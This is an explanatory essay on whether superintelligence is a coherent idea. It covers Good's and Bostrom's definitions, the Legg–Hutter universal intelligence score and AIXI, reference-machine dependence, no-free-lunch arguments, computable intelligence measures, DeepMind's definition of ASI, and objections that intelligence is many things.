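# Is superintelligence a coherent idea, and what limits what a superintelligence could know?

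## What do people mean by superintelligence?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far exceeds human beings at nearly all intellectual tasks. It could be biological, but most people who use the word mean a machine, and they often shorten "artificial superintelligence" to ASI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower level of ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Some researchers now treat ASI as an engineering target. Others doubt that the word refers to anything definite, or that a mind could differ from a well-equipped human one in more than speed and memory.

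### From Good's machine to Bostrom's definition

People worried about superintelligence before they defined it. In a lecture on the dangers of AI, Wilks (2019) traces the worry to the mathematician Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Turing thought people ought to feel "greatly humbled" even if they could still switch the machine off. The statistician I. J. Good later described how machines could come to surpass people. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that once engineers had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow.

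Six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) gave a definition that people still quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that those machines could design even better ones, leading to an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

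Good's argument depends on a machine of the right kind already existing, and on each round of design leaving room for another. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that nobody needed to build a machine as intelligent as a man, because people can already make human brains more easily in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, it was fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He cited an existing estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that the value might turn out to be negative.

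The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea of superintelligence to a wide readership, and his definition changed over time. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people in almost every field, and he counted social skills and wisdom as well as creativity in science. The definition excluded companies and the scientific community. Bostrom wrote that they can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. In a short 2009 essay, *Superintelligence*, he wrote that human brain power was probably the main thing slowing the development of civilisation, which helps explain why he thought a better brain would matter so much.

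The standard definition today comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As quoted by Erler and Müller (2025) in *AI as IA*, it covers any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A domain is a subject or activity with its own facts and tests of success. Bostrom offered the definition as tentative. It leaves open what the mind runs on and whether it has conscious experience, but it does require breadth. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess far better than nearly everyone but could do nothing else. Erler and Müller class it, along with Google's game-playing program AlphaZero, as a "domain-specific" or narrow superintelligence. Without that qualifier, "superintelligence" means the general kind.

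### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

"Greatly exceeds" could mean several things, and Bostrom's book separates three of them.

A **speed superintelligence** does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. The simplest example is a whole brain emulation (a simulation of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does) running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. This form is the easiest to picture because it involves no new kind of thought. An obvious weakness is that the outside world would not speed up too, so it would still have to wait a year for the results of a year-long experiment.

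A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, a planet with present-day technology and a million times the present population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once. Such a collective would do best on work that can be split into parts for people to do in parallel and check separately.

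In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to this chapter for an online reading group, one participant argued that MegaEarth's discoveries would not grow in proportion to its population. Athens in the fourth century BC had perhaps a few hundred intellectuals and still had Aristotle. By the participant's own unpublished count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between a thousand and ten thousand from 1800 to 2000. The participant thought science was limited by organisation, because nobody can read, let alone absorb, most of what scientists produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The decline fits both explanations, and under either one a million times as many people need not make a million times as many discoveries, so MegaEarth's lead over Earth could be much smaller than its population suggests.

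Bostrom compares the collective form of superintelligence with the best existing systems, including human organisations, rather than with individuals. A large university already outperforms any one person at a great many things, so it would qualify if the comparison were with individuals. Another participant in the same discussion found Bostrom's standard odd, because the threshold rises whenever organisations improve.

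A **quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in some way other than speed. Bostrom argues that elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people do, yet they have no complex language and little capacity for abstract reasoning or long-term planning. He infers that something in the architecture of the human brain makes the difference. A quality superintelligence might be a mind with a built-in faculty that no human has and that is as useful to it as language is to people. Bostrom admits that the notion is murky, since nobody has met a mind above the human range. The example does not clarify it much, because it leaves the faculty unspecified.

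Bostrom thinks any one of the three forms could, given time, develop the technology to build the other two. Their direct abilities are harder to rank. The reading-group guide suggests that a fast enough single mind could match a collective at nearly everything, since it could work through the parts of a task one after another. If so, the collective form is mostly a way to gain speed, and only the quality form would offer something altogether new.

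### Four separate questions

An argument about superintelligence may concern any of four questions, and people can easily switch between them without noticing. *Coherence* concerns whether the description is free of contradiction. *Definability* concerns whether anyone can make the description exact enough that two people looking at the same system would agree on whether it qualifies. *Possibility* concerns whether the laws of physics allow such a system, and *likelihood* concerns whether anyone will build one.

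Whether a description is exact, coherent, physically possible or likely to be realised are separate questions. "The largest number" is exact, which makes its contradiction easy to find, because adding one to any candidate gives a larger number. "Far taller than any person" is vague, since "far" sets no exact height, but it is coherent and physically possible, as giraffes show. A human being fifty metres tall is an exact and coherent idea but physically impossible, because weight grows with the cube of height and the strength of bone only with the square. A solid stone pyramid two hundred metres high is exact, coherent and possible, but will probably never be built because nobody wants to pay for it.

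If a description contradicts itself, nothing can satisfy it, so the thing it describes is neither possible nor likely. But an idea can be vague, physically impossible, or unlikely and still be coherent. A small change may also fix a contradictory description, such as replacing "the largest number" with "the largest number anyone has written down".

Good's definition needs the same kind of repair. Two competent players of noughts and crosses always draw, so no machine can far surpass a good human player at it, and therefore no machine can far surpass people at everything. *Superintelligent*, a short reference entry by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, deals with this by requiring a superintelligence, in every domain, either to beat all humans by a significant margin or to play optimally, meaning that nothing could do better. Bostrom's "virtually all" avoids the same problem less precisely.

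*Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016) raises the objection that it might be impossible for a machine to outdo people in every facet of intelligence. People can think far more than they can communicate, while computers pass on results about as fast as they produce them. If human emotional intelligence grew out of that communication bottleneck, a machine without the bottleneck might be unable to reproduce it. This objection has some force against definitions that say "every", but much less against those that say "virtually all". There is also some evidence against it. Genewein and colleagues observe that training on human data seems to give large models some grasp of human abstractions.

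A wrong forecast about the likelihood of superintelligence does not settle the other questions. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that does not make his definition any worse. Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argued that current and foreseeable models could not reach general intelligence, but granted that it may be achievable with future techniques. This rejects the likelihood of success, at least with today's methods, while leaving open whether it is possible. One of Roitblat's reasons was that the models could not solve problems that require insight unless people had already found the answer and written it down.

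That reason is less convincing now. The AI feats that Genewein and colleagues list for 2026 include a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can break down in finite time. They also include a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns quantum speed-ups, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Outside mathematics, AI translated a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language into another in under two weeks, and it found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. They set a much higher bar for ASI, which would have to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts.

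### Programs, prior probabilities and feedback

Most attempts to define "far more intelligent" precisely, and most proofs about what no mind could know, use a few ideas from the theory of computation and from probability.

A **program** is a finite list of instructions so exact that a machine can follow them without judgement. A problem is **computable** if some program gives the right answer to every instance of it after finitely many steps. Multiplication is computable because the method children learn at school works for any two whole numbers. A computable problem can still be impossible to solve in practice, because solving it may take more steps than there is time for in the life of the universe.

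To reason about all programs at once, mathematicians use the **Turing machine**, which Turing described in 1936. It has a tape that can grow without limit, divided into squares, and a head that looks at one square at a time. The head follows a fixed table of rules. Depending on the symbol in front of it and the machine's current internal state, it can write a symbol, move one square left or right, change state, or stop. Suppose the tape holds a row of five strokes. A machine that moves right past every stroke, writes a stroke on the first blank square, and then stops will leave six, so it adds one. Machines with longer tables can do anything a modern computer does, only more slowly. Some Turing machines can read a description of any other and imitate it. This ability to run any program, given enough time and memory, is called *computational universality*. Ordinary computers have it if one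 ignores their finite memory, and so does a patient person with a pencil and endless paper. According to Genewein and colleagues, the conjecture that a Turing machine could simulate any physical process that uses finite resources is widely accepted.

A **prior probability** is how likely someone takes a claim to be before seeing a given piece of evidence. Suppose you think there is 1 chance in 100 that a coin has two heads, and it then lands heads five times in a row. A two-headed coin would always do that and a fair one would do it one time in 32, so the odds in favour of two heads rise from 1:99 to 32:99, a probability of about 24 per cent. After ten heads in a row, it is about 91 per cent. Someone who began at 1 in a million would still think the coin was almost certainly fair. Someone who began at exactly zero would never change their mind, which is why, according to Gizmodo, Good gave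 the existence of God a small positive probability although he did not believe in it. Priors also affect ordinary perception. Good mentions a trick for selling speech synthesisers, which is to tell listeners beforehand what the machine will say so that they find it easy to understand.

**Feedback** is information about the result of an action that changes what the actor does next. A thermostat gets it from the temperature of the room. Good expected his machine to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. In AI research, feedback is often a *reward*, a number that measures how well the learner did but doesn't show what it should have done instead. The Legg–Hutter score, the best-known attempt to measure general intelligence, is the sum of the rewards an agent can expect across every computable environment, with more weight on the simpler ones.

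## Can mathematics define intelligence far above the human level?

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence gives no measure of "greatly exceeds", so nobody can calculate anything from it. Legg and Hutter (2007) developed the best-known mathematical alternative in *Universal Intelligence*, starting from a comparison of psychologists' definitions of intelligence. Most of these described an individual who pursues a goal without fully knowing their surroundings, and who therefore has to learn. Legg and Hutter condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a survey of rival definitions, counts this kind of definition as one of the closest to a consensus among researchers. Legg and Hutter then expressed each part of their sentence mathematically.

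### The Legg–Hutter score, term by term

An *agent* is anything that receives signals and chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing keys, and an *environment* is whatever the agent interacts with. The environment produces an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone repeatedly tosses two 50-cent coins while a player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If they are biased, another guess may pay better, and a good player will eventually notice this.

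The score of an agent π, summed over every computable environment μ, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so no agent can earn an unlimited score in any one environment.

The sign Σ means "add up". An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each possible next signal. The signals can still be random. For example, a very short program can calculate the odds for a fair coin, even though no program can predict the tosses. Legg and Hutter thought computable environments were the largest reasonable class.

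The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long string of random digits has high complexity because, almost certainly, no program much shorter than the string will print it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's counts about a thousandth as much.

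Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test expects 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which no examiner would accept.

An agent that prefers simple hypotheses will do well on average under these weights, though not every time. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player wins a note by saying "yes" and loses it by saying "no". Any intelligent player is saying "yes" by the thirteenth note, but the stranger shoots anyone who says "yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might survive. Averaging over all environments keeps such luck from affecting the result much.

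The weights rank simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue gets high reward at chess but little elsewhere, and chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. Remembering two steps back raises the score further, as does also planning two steps ahead.

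Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of the formula. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. They accept that a vast table of ready-made answers could therefore have a very high score. Other researchers disagree with leaving efficiency out. Wang, quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, defines intelligence as a capacity to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources".

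### AIXI, the agent at the top

Hutter introduced an agent called AIXI in 2000. He and Legg later built the score from AIXI's equations, and AIXI has the highest possible score.

AIXI does not know what environment it is in, so it starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and uses the weights 2^(−K) as prior probabilities. If the shortest program for a fair coin took 3 bits and the shortest for a coin that always lands heads took 6, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/64, so AIXI would begin by treating the fair coin as 8 times as likely. It then updates these probabilities as evidence comes in, so a run of heads could make the always-heads coin the more likely hypothesis.

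AIXI then plans by considering, for each action it could take, every sequence of observations, rewards and later actions that might follow. It weights each sequence by its probability under the current mix of hypotheses and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Genewein and colleagues explain that this also determines how much AIXI should explore. An unfamiliar action is worth trying if what AIXI learns from it is likely to bring enough extra reward later. Once AIXI is sure enough about its environment, it stops exploring.

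The score is an agent's expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with certain weights. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction, because it chooses its actions to maximise that same weighted average. It is not the best agent in every environment. For example, the stranger with the ten-dollar notes would probably shoot it. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a learning method, so the fair comparison is with a method of training models rather than with a trained model. A specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but as the tests broaden towards all computable tasks, AIXI must eventually outperform it, provided AIXI has seen the same training data.

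Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute K in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that prints some string, you would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those never stop, and no general method can identify all of them. You can lower your estimate of K by finding a shorter program, but you may never know whether you have reached the true value. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the score as only "asymptotically computable" and warn that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward. AIXI also reasons only about computable environments and is not computable itself, so it cannot represent itself as part of the world.

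AIXI is incomputable, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to the top score. Their version of the score gives less weight to later rewards, so an agent only has to copy AIXI's choices over a long enough opening period. A finite table of those choices exists mathematically, but nobody has a way to fill it in.

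### How the choice of machine can reverse a ranking

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, just as the length of a sentence depends on the language, so mathematicians have to pick one universal Turing machine, called the *reference machine*, to define K. Suppose agent 1 earns reward only in environment A and agent 2 only in environment B, and each earns the full reward of 1 there. The table shows their scores on two reference machines.

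| Reference machine | Shortest program for A | Shortest program for B | Score of agent 1 | Score of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 5 bits | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| Second | 5 bits | 2 bits | 1/32 | 1/4 |

Agent 1 is eight times as intelligent as agent 2 on the first machine and an eighth as intelligent on the second, even though neither agent has changed.

The standard reply is the *invariance theorem*, which states that for any two universal machines there is a constant c such that the complexity of any string differs between them by at most c bits. The first machine can simulate the second, so it has a program that acts as a translator. Adding this translator to the front of a program for the second machine gives a program for the first that produces the same output. A string's shortest program on the first machine is therefore longer than its shortest program on the second by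 at most the length of the translator, and the same argument works in the other direction.

This is reassuring for a string whose complexity is about a million bits, since a translator of a few hundred bits hardly matters. But in the Legg–Hutter score K is an exponent, so a difference of c bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^c. In the example, a difference of only 3 bits allows a factor of 8, which is enough to reverse the ranking. A translator of 100 bits would allow a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter admitted that agents' relative scores can change with the reference machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if everyone used simple machines.

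Eight years later Hutter helped to show how large the effect can be. Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, however foolish, such as doing nothing. They then describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but never rewards the agent again once it departs from the policy, an outcome they call hell. Finally, they choose a reference machine that gives this environment about half of all the weight, and they call the resulting prior a *dogmatic prior*. AIXI with that machine will follow the policy as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so. If hell doesn't exist, AIXI never finds out, because an agent that follows the policy sees the same things either way. If the policy is to predict every third digit of a binary sequence correctly and get the rest wrong, AIXI will do worse than someone guessing by coin toss.

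The score can go just as badly wrong. If AIXI uses an ordinary reference machine, the score can still give 99.9 per cent of the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. AIXI then scores less than 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores more than 0.999. Similarly, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores almost as high as possible on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg–Hutter score is "entirely subjective".

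These machines are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" that would rule them out. One suggestion is to require short translators between the chosen machine and some standard one, but somebody still has to choose the standard. The requirement also excludes fewer contrived machines than one might hope. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, a dogmatic machine on which AIXI obeys whenever it expects a reward above one thousandth needs a translator of only ten bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The mathematician Markus Müller used translator lengths to set the odds of moving from one machine to another, then asked which machines would come up most often in the long run. He found that the process never settles down.

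The choice of reference machine matters much less for prediction than for action. When a program only has to predict the next digit of a computable sequence, changing the reference machine alters the bound on its total number of mistakes only by a constant. The program sees the true digit after each guess, so it eventually overcomes even a bad prior. An agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad prior can stop it from ever trying the action that would correct that prior. Researchers had conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally in any computable environment. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), this is false in general, but extra exploration can reduce the problem. Leike and Hutter warn that an agent that explores enough to escape any prior must sometimes take actions it believes to be very dangerous. Better exploration also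 doesn't make the score less dependent on the reference machine.

### No free lunch

Another objection is that no learner can be generally better than any other. The mathematician David Wolpert proved a family of such results, called the *no-free-lunch theorems*. In the version for learning, if every possible problem is equally likely, all learners do equally well on average on cases they have not seen.

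Suppose, for example, that a learner sees the first three digits of a four-digit binary string and has to guess the fourth, and that all sixteen possible strings are equally likely. Whatever the first three digits are, two strings match them, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. Any rule for guessing is therefore right for eight of the sixteen strings, so "continue the pattern" does no better than "break the pattern".

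Some critics concluded from the no-free-lunch theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their score, because they do not treat all environments as equally likely. This is correct, but it leaves open whether simple environments deserve the extra weight they get. If all environments were equally likely, almost none would have a pattern to find. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are far fewer short programs than strings.

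*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that data from a uniform spread of problems can almost never be compressed much, whereas neural networks can compress the datasets people care about a great deal. The paper also reports that modern networks are biased towards simple patterns, and that this bias carries over to unfamiliar material. For example, networks designed for images had a bias towards simplicity that was relevant even to tables of data quite unlike images. When different subjects share that much structure, one learner can be better than another across nearly all of them, and the no free lunch theorem is no reason to think that people are already the best.

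*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but argues that Occam's razor does not justify the Legg–Hutter weights. The evidence about compression supports a general preference for simple hypotheses, but it does not show that each extra bit should halve a hypothesis's weight, or which machine to use for counting the bits.

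### Measures that people can calculate

Newer proposals are less general than the Legg–Hutter score, but people can compute them. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines a system's *intelligence density* as the logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can produce, divided by the length of its full description. Two outputs are independent if knowing one barely helps to describe the other. A single XOR gate, the circuit that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, has two possible outputs and takes about four bits to describe, so its density is about 1/4. Choi points out that nobody could compute the Legg–Hutter score even for this gate.

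Choi is more interested in how the density changes as a task grows. A table of products needs a new entry for every pair of numbers, so its density falls towards zero as it gets larger. The method children learn at school takes about 800 bits to describe, including the ten-by-ten multiplication table, and works for numbers of any length. Choi estimates its density at about 6.6n/800 for numbers of n digits, which overtakes the XOR gate's density at 31 digits and keeps growing. In Choi's terms, a system *memorises* if its description has to grow with its range of outputs, and *knows* if a fixed description covers an unlimited range. Choi's view of giant tables is close to the opposite of Legg and Hutter's. A table that stored a reply to every possible 100-word conversation would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, so its density would be practically zero however good its replies were.

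Choi's distinction helps separate understanding a method from storing its results, but it does not help much with superintelligence. By Choi's classification, a multiplication program, a chess engine, a large language model and a human brain all know their subjects. Among systems that know, density measures compactness, so small specialised programs tend to score higher than broad minds with long descriptions. A superintelligence with a huge description could have a lower density than a pocket calculator. Choi's measure also does not account for how much training a system needed, which is central to the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence.

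In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) stays closer to Legg and Hutter's idea and turns it into a test. Each question is a sequence to continue, as in an intelligence test. He measures difficulty by *Levin complexity*, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length and takes the lowest total among programs that produce the answer. This measure is computable because a program that runs for too long cannot have the lowest total. Each extra bit of Levin complexity doubles the work of finding the answer by systematically searching through programs.

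Hernández-Orallo's reference machine is a language model, and its programs are instructions in English. For the sequence "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", a suitable program is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". Its length in bits depends on the probability the model assigns to those words after reading the sequence, so rules that are familiar in human culture take few bits. A fairly weak model can set questions that much stronger models get wrong, because the test-setter generates the sequence from the rule, while the examinee has to infer the rule from the sequence. Hernández-Orallo also rejects any sequence for which a different rule of similar length would give a different continuation.

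Of 151 candidate questions, 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference machine. Hernández-Orallo gave these 51 questions to twelve language models. Success fell steadily as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. On questions above 190 bits, the strongest model tested, GPT-5.6-sol, had a fitted success rate below one in three. The hardest question was at 380 bits. The scale therefore extends measurably above the level of at least that frontier model, although only a few questions are in that range.

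The choice of reference machine still matters. When Hernández-Orallo used Phi-4 instead, GPT-5.6-sol reached the same one-in-three point at 178 bits. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with Qwen3-14B as the reference, but below it with Phi-4. Chance may explain the swap, because the two reference machines certified different sets of questions, with only a few dozen in each. GPT-5.6-sol came first with both, which suggests that results vary much less between sensible reference machines than between Leike and Hutter's contrived ones.

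### Where people fall on the scale

For a fixed reference machine, the Legg–Hutter score has a maximum, and AIXI reaches it. The idea of an agent that no other agent can beat on average across all computable environments is therefore coherent, even if physics rules out AIXI itself.

No one knows where humans fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, where they would quickly see the pattern, but could not say how they would do in more complex ones. Human brains evolved to process sights and sounds, but most computable environments offer only streams of symbols. Legg and Hutter suggested that people might not score very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms. Researchers could estimate a score by testing people in a sample of randomly generated environments, but the result would depend on the sample, the reference machine and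 how the symbols appeared on the screen.

Even an exact human score would not show how much higher a score must be to count as "far above" it. The highest possible score is below 1, so if people scored 0.6, no agent could score twice as much. A gap of 0.01 might separate a person from a slightly quicker person, or from a machine that masters thousands of complicated environments that each carry a tiny weight in the score. The formula ranks agents, but it can't be used to tell which differences between them would matter to anyone.

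Genewein and colleagues, whose group includes both Legg and Hutter, use the score to give formal support to the idea that intelligence is a continuum, with AGI some way along it, ASI a good deal further and AIXI at the end. They call this use "not literal" and do not try to derive a threshold for superintelligence from the scale. They also cite algorithms that approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, although the simplest versions need enormous increases in computing for modest gains. This use of the score is reasonable, because arguing that there is room above the human level does not require an exact human score. But the large gap between AGI and ASI is part of how they describe the two, and they do not derive it from the formula. A smooth continuum also depends on a sensible reference machine. On the machine that sends AIXI to hell for its first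 action, no agent scores between 0.001 and 0.999.

Genewein and colleagues also consider the objection that an average over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. One could count only tasks of present or future human interest, but then many of the proofs about AIXI would no longer apply. A less drastic option is to choose a reference machine on which such tasks have short programs, roughly as Hernández-Orallo does with a language model. Leike and Hutter showed that the freedom to choose this machine is a weakness, but here it lets people specify which tasks matter, which they must do before calculating anything.

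## Can superintelligence be defined by comparison with people?

A formula that ranks agents does not show which score is far above the human level, so most researchers compare machines with people directly. They then have to decide which people to use, what equipment those people have and how long they may work. "Human performance" can mean what a median adult can do with a pencil, or what the whole staff of a drug company can do with its laboratories and computers, which is far harder to beat.

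### Thirty thousand experts and the year 2010

Genewein and colleagues give an unusually specific definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI). An ASI would reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. Genewein and colleagues compare this group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The ASI would also finish at least ten times faster, and it must be able to do all this for virtually every kind of task. For example, a group of 30,000 would put in 300,000 person-years, and the ASI would have about one year to do better.

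Some tasks do not divide well. Thirty thousand novelists working together would probably not write a better novel than the best of them would alone. The human result therefore means the best that people recruited from the entire population could achieve, either alone or in a team of the ideal size. This definition also avoids the question of whether a system that runs as a million copies is one mind or many, because the system has to beat people however they organise themselves.

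The definition includes a date because human performance keeps rising as tools and education improve. Without one, "better than anything people can do" contradicts itself in the extreme case where people build a superintelligence and use it. Its results would count as theirs, so no machine could outdo them. Holding the tools at their 2010 level removes the contradiction, provided that the experts could not build an ASI within their ten years and use it. Genewein and colleagues assume that they could not. AI researchers did not build one between 2010 and 2020, which supports the assumption, although nobody was coordinating their work.

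The drawback is that nobody can run the comparison, because it would require hiring 30,000 experts and taking away everything invented since 2010. Judges would have to estimate what the group would have done. This is sometimes easy, as when a machine takes a week to solve a problem that a research field had failed to solve after decades of work. Judges would then have good reason to say the machine had passed on that problem. Estimating is much harder for a task with no record of human attempts, such as designing the institutions of a city on Mars.

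Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. This definition doesn't require specifying a date or a group size. A chess engine would meet the standard for chess if a grandmaster working with it never improved on its moves. The definition also rules out weak systems, because people working with one could ignore it, do the work themselves, and outperform the system alone.

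They rejected it for two reasons. It could set a much higher standard, because people who use AI to extend their own abilities might still add something long after the system alone could outperform every unaided group. They also thought it would encourage the common mistake of overlooking that, even if people could contribute no useful thinking, someone would still have to decide which of the system's products were worth having.

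A system would fall between AGI and ASI, as Genewein and colleagues define them, if it matched the best human practitioner in every profession, from oncology to tax law to structural engineering, but surpassed none of them. No person has ever had that range, and Genewein and colleagues say such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. "Exceeds human beings" can therefore refer to the range of a system's abilities or to its level of skill in each field, and their threshold for ASI requires both.

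### The objection that intelligence is many things

All these comparisons assume that it makes sense to call one mind more intelligent than another. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, denied this in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which very few people could do, but that does not make squirrels smarter than people. Kelly expected AI to produce many new kinds of thinking, each good at different things.

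Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the objection more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but deny that anyone can turn it into a single number without arbitrary choices. Suppose a researcher lists every type of task, gives each a weight, tests a system on all of them and combines the results into a score of 3.56. Another researcher could choose different weights that are about as plausible and get a very different score. Leike and Hutter proved something similar about the Legg–Hutter score, where the choice of reference machine sets the weights.

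Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a single underlying faculty produces success at all these tasks. If one did, researchers could try to measure it, and the difficulty would be smaller. Picking out objects in a cluttered room, for instance, takes very complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out, however, would exclude a large part of what human brains do. IQ scores may correlate with other abilities in people, but that doesn't show that they would in machines. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this obviously does not establish human-level general intelligence.

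They also find the human standard too narrow, because a test built around what people do well will place people near the top. People cannot detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most of their plans would fail at once in the deep sea.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence", because AI combines superhuman skill with mistakes that few people would make. For example, changes too small for people to see can make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments from 2019 which showed that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the data that people do not notice, though critics took the errors as proof that the classifiers understood nothing. People also have blind spots, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these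 that people lack general intelligence. Likewise, one brilliant performance does not show that a system is good at anything else.

They expect people to stay ahead at some things as long as AI has a different architecture from the brain, so they think systems that outperform people at only some things are much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms them at virtually everything. This prediction does not follow from the claim that intelligence has many dimensions. A different architecture is a good reason to expect strengths and weaknesses in unfamiliar places, but a weaker reason to expect the weaknesses to fall below the human level. For example, a pocket calculator works nothing like a brain, yet people no longer beat it at any type of long multiplication.

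### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

In December 2025 two well-known AI researchers disagreed in public about whether even human intelligence is general. The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people feel general but are highly specialised. For example, he said people are bad at chess because, unlike machines, they cannot hold enough positions in memory to search through the possible moves.

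Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he said that brains and large AI models are both approximately Turing machines, whose architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. Hassabis found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

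LeCun and three co-authors argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are limited. They think this holds even if brains are roughly Turing machines, which they consider far from obvious. On this view, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since writing a program that plays far better is no longer particularly difficult.

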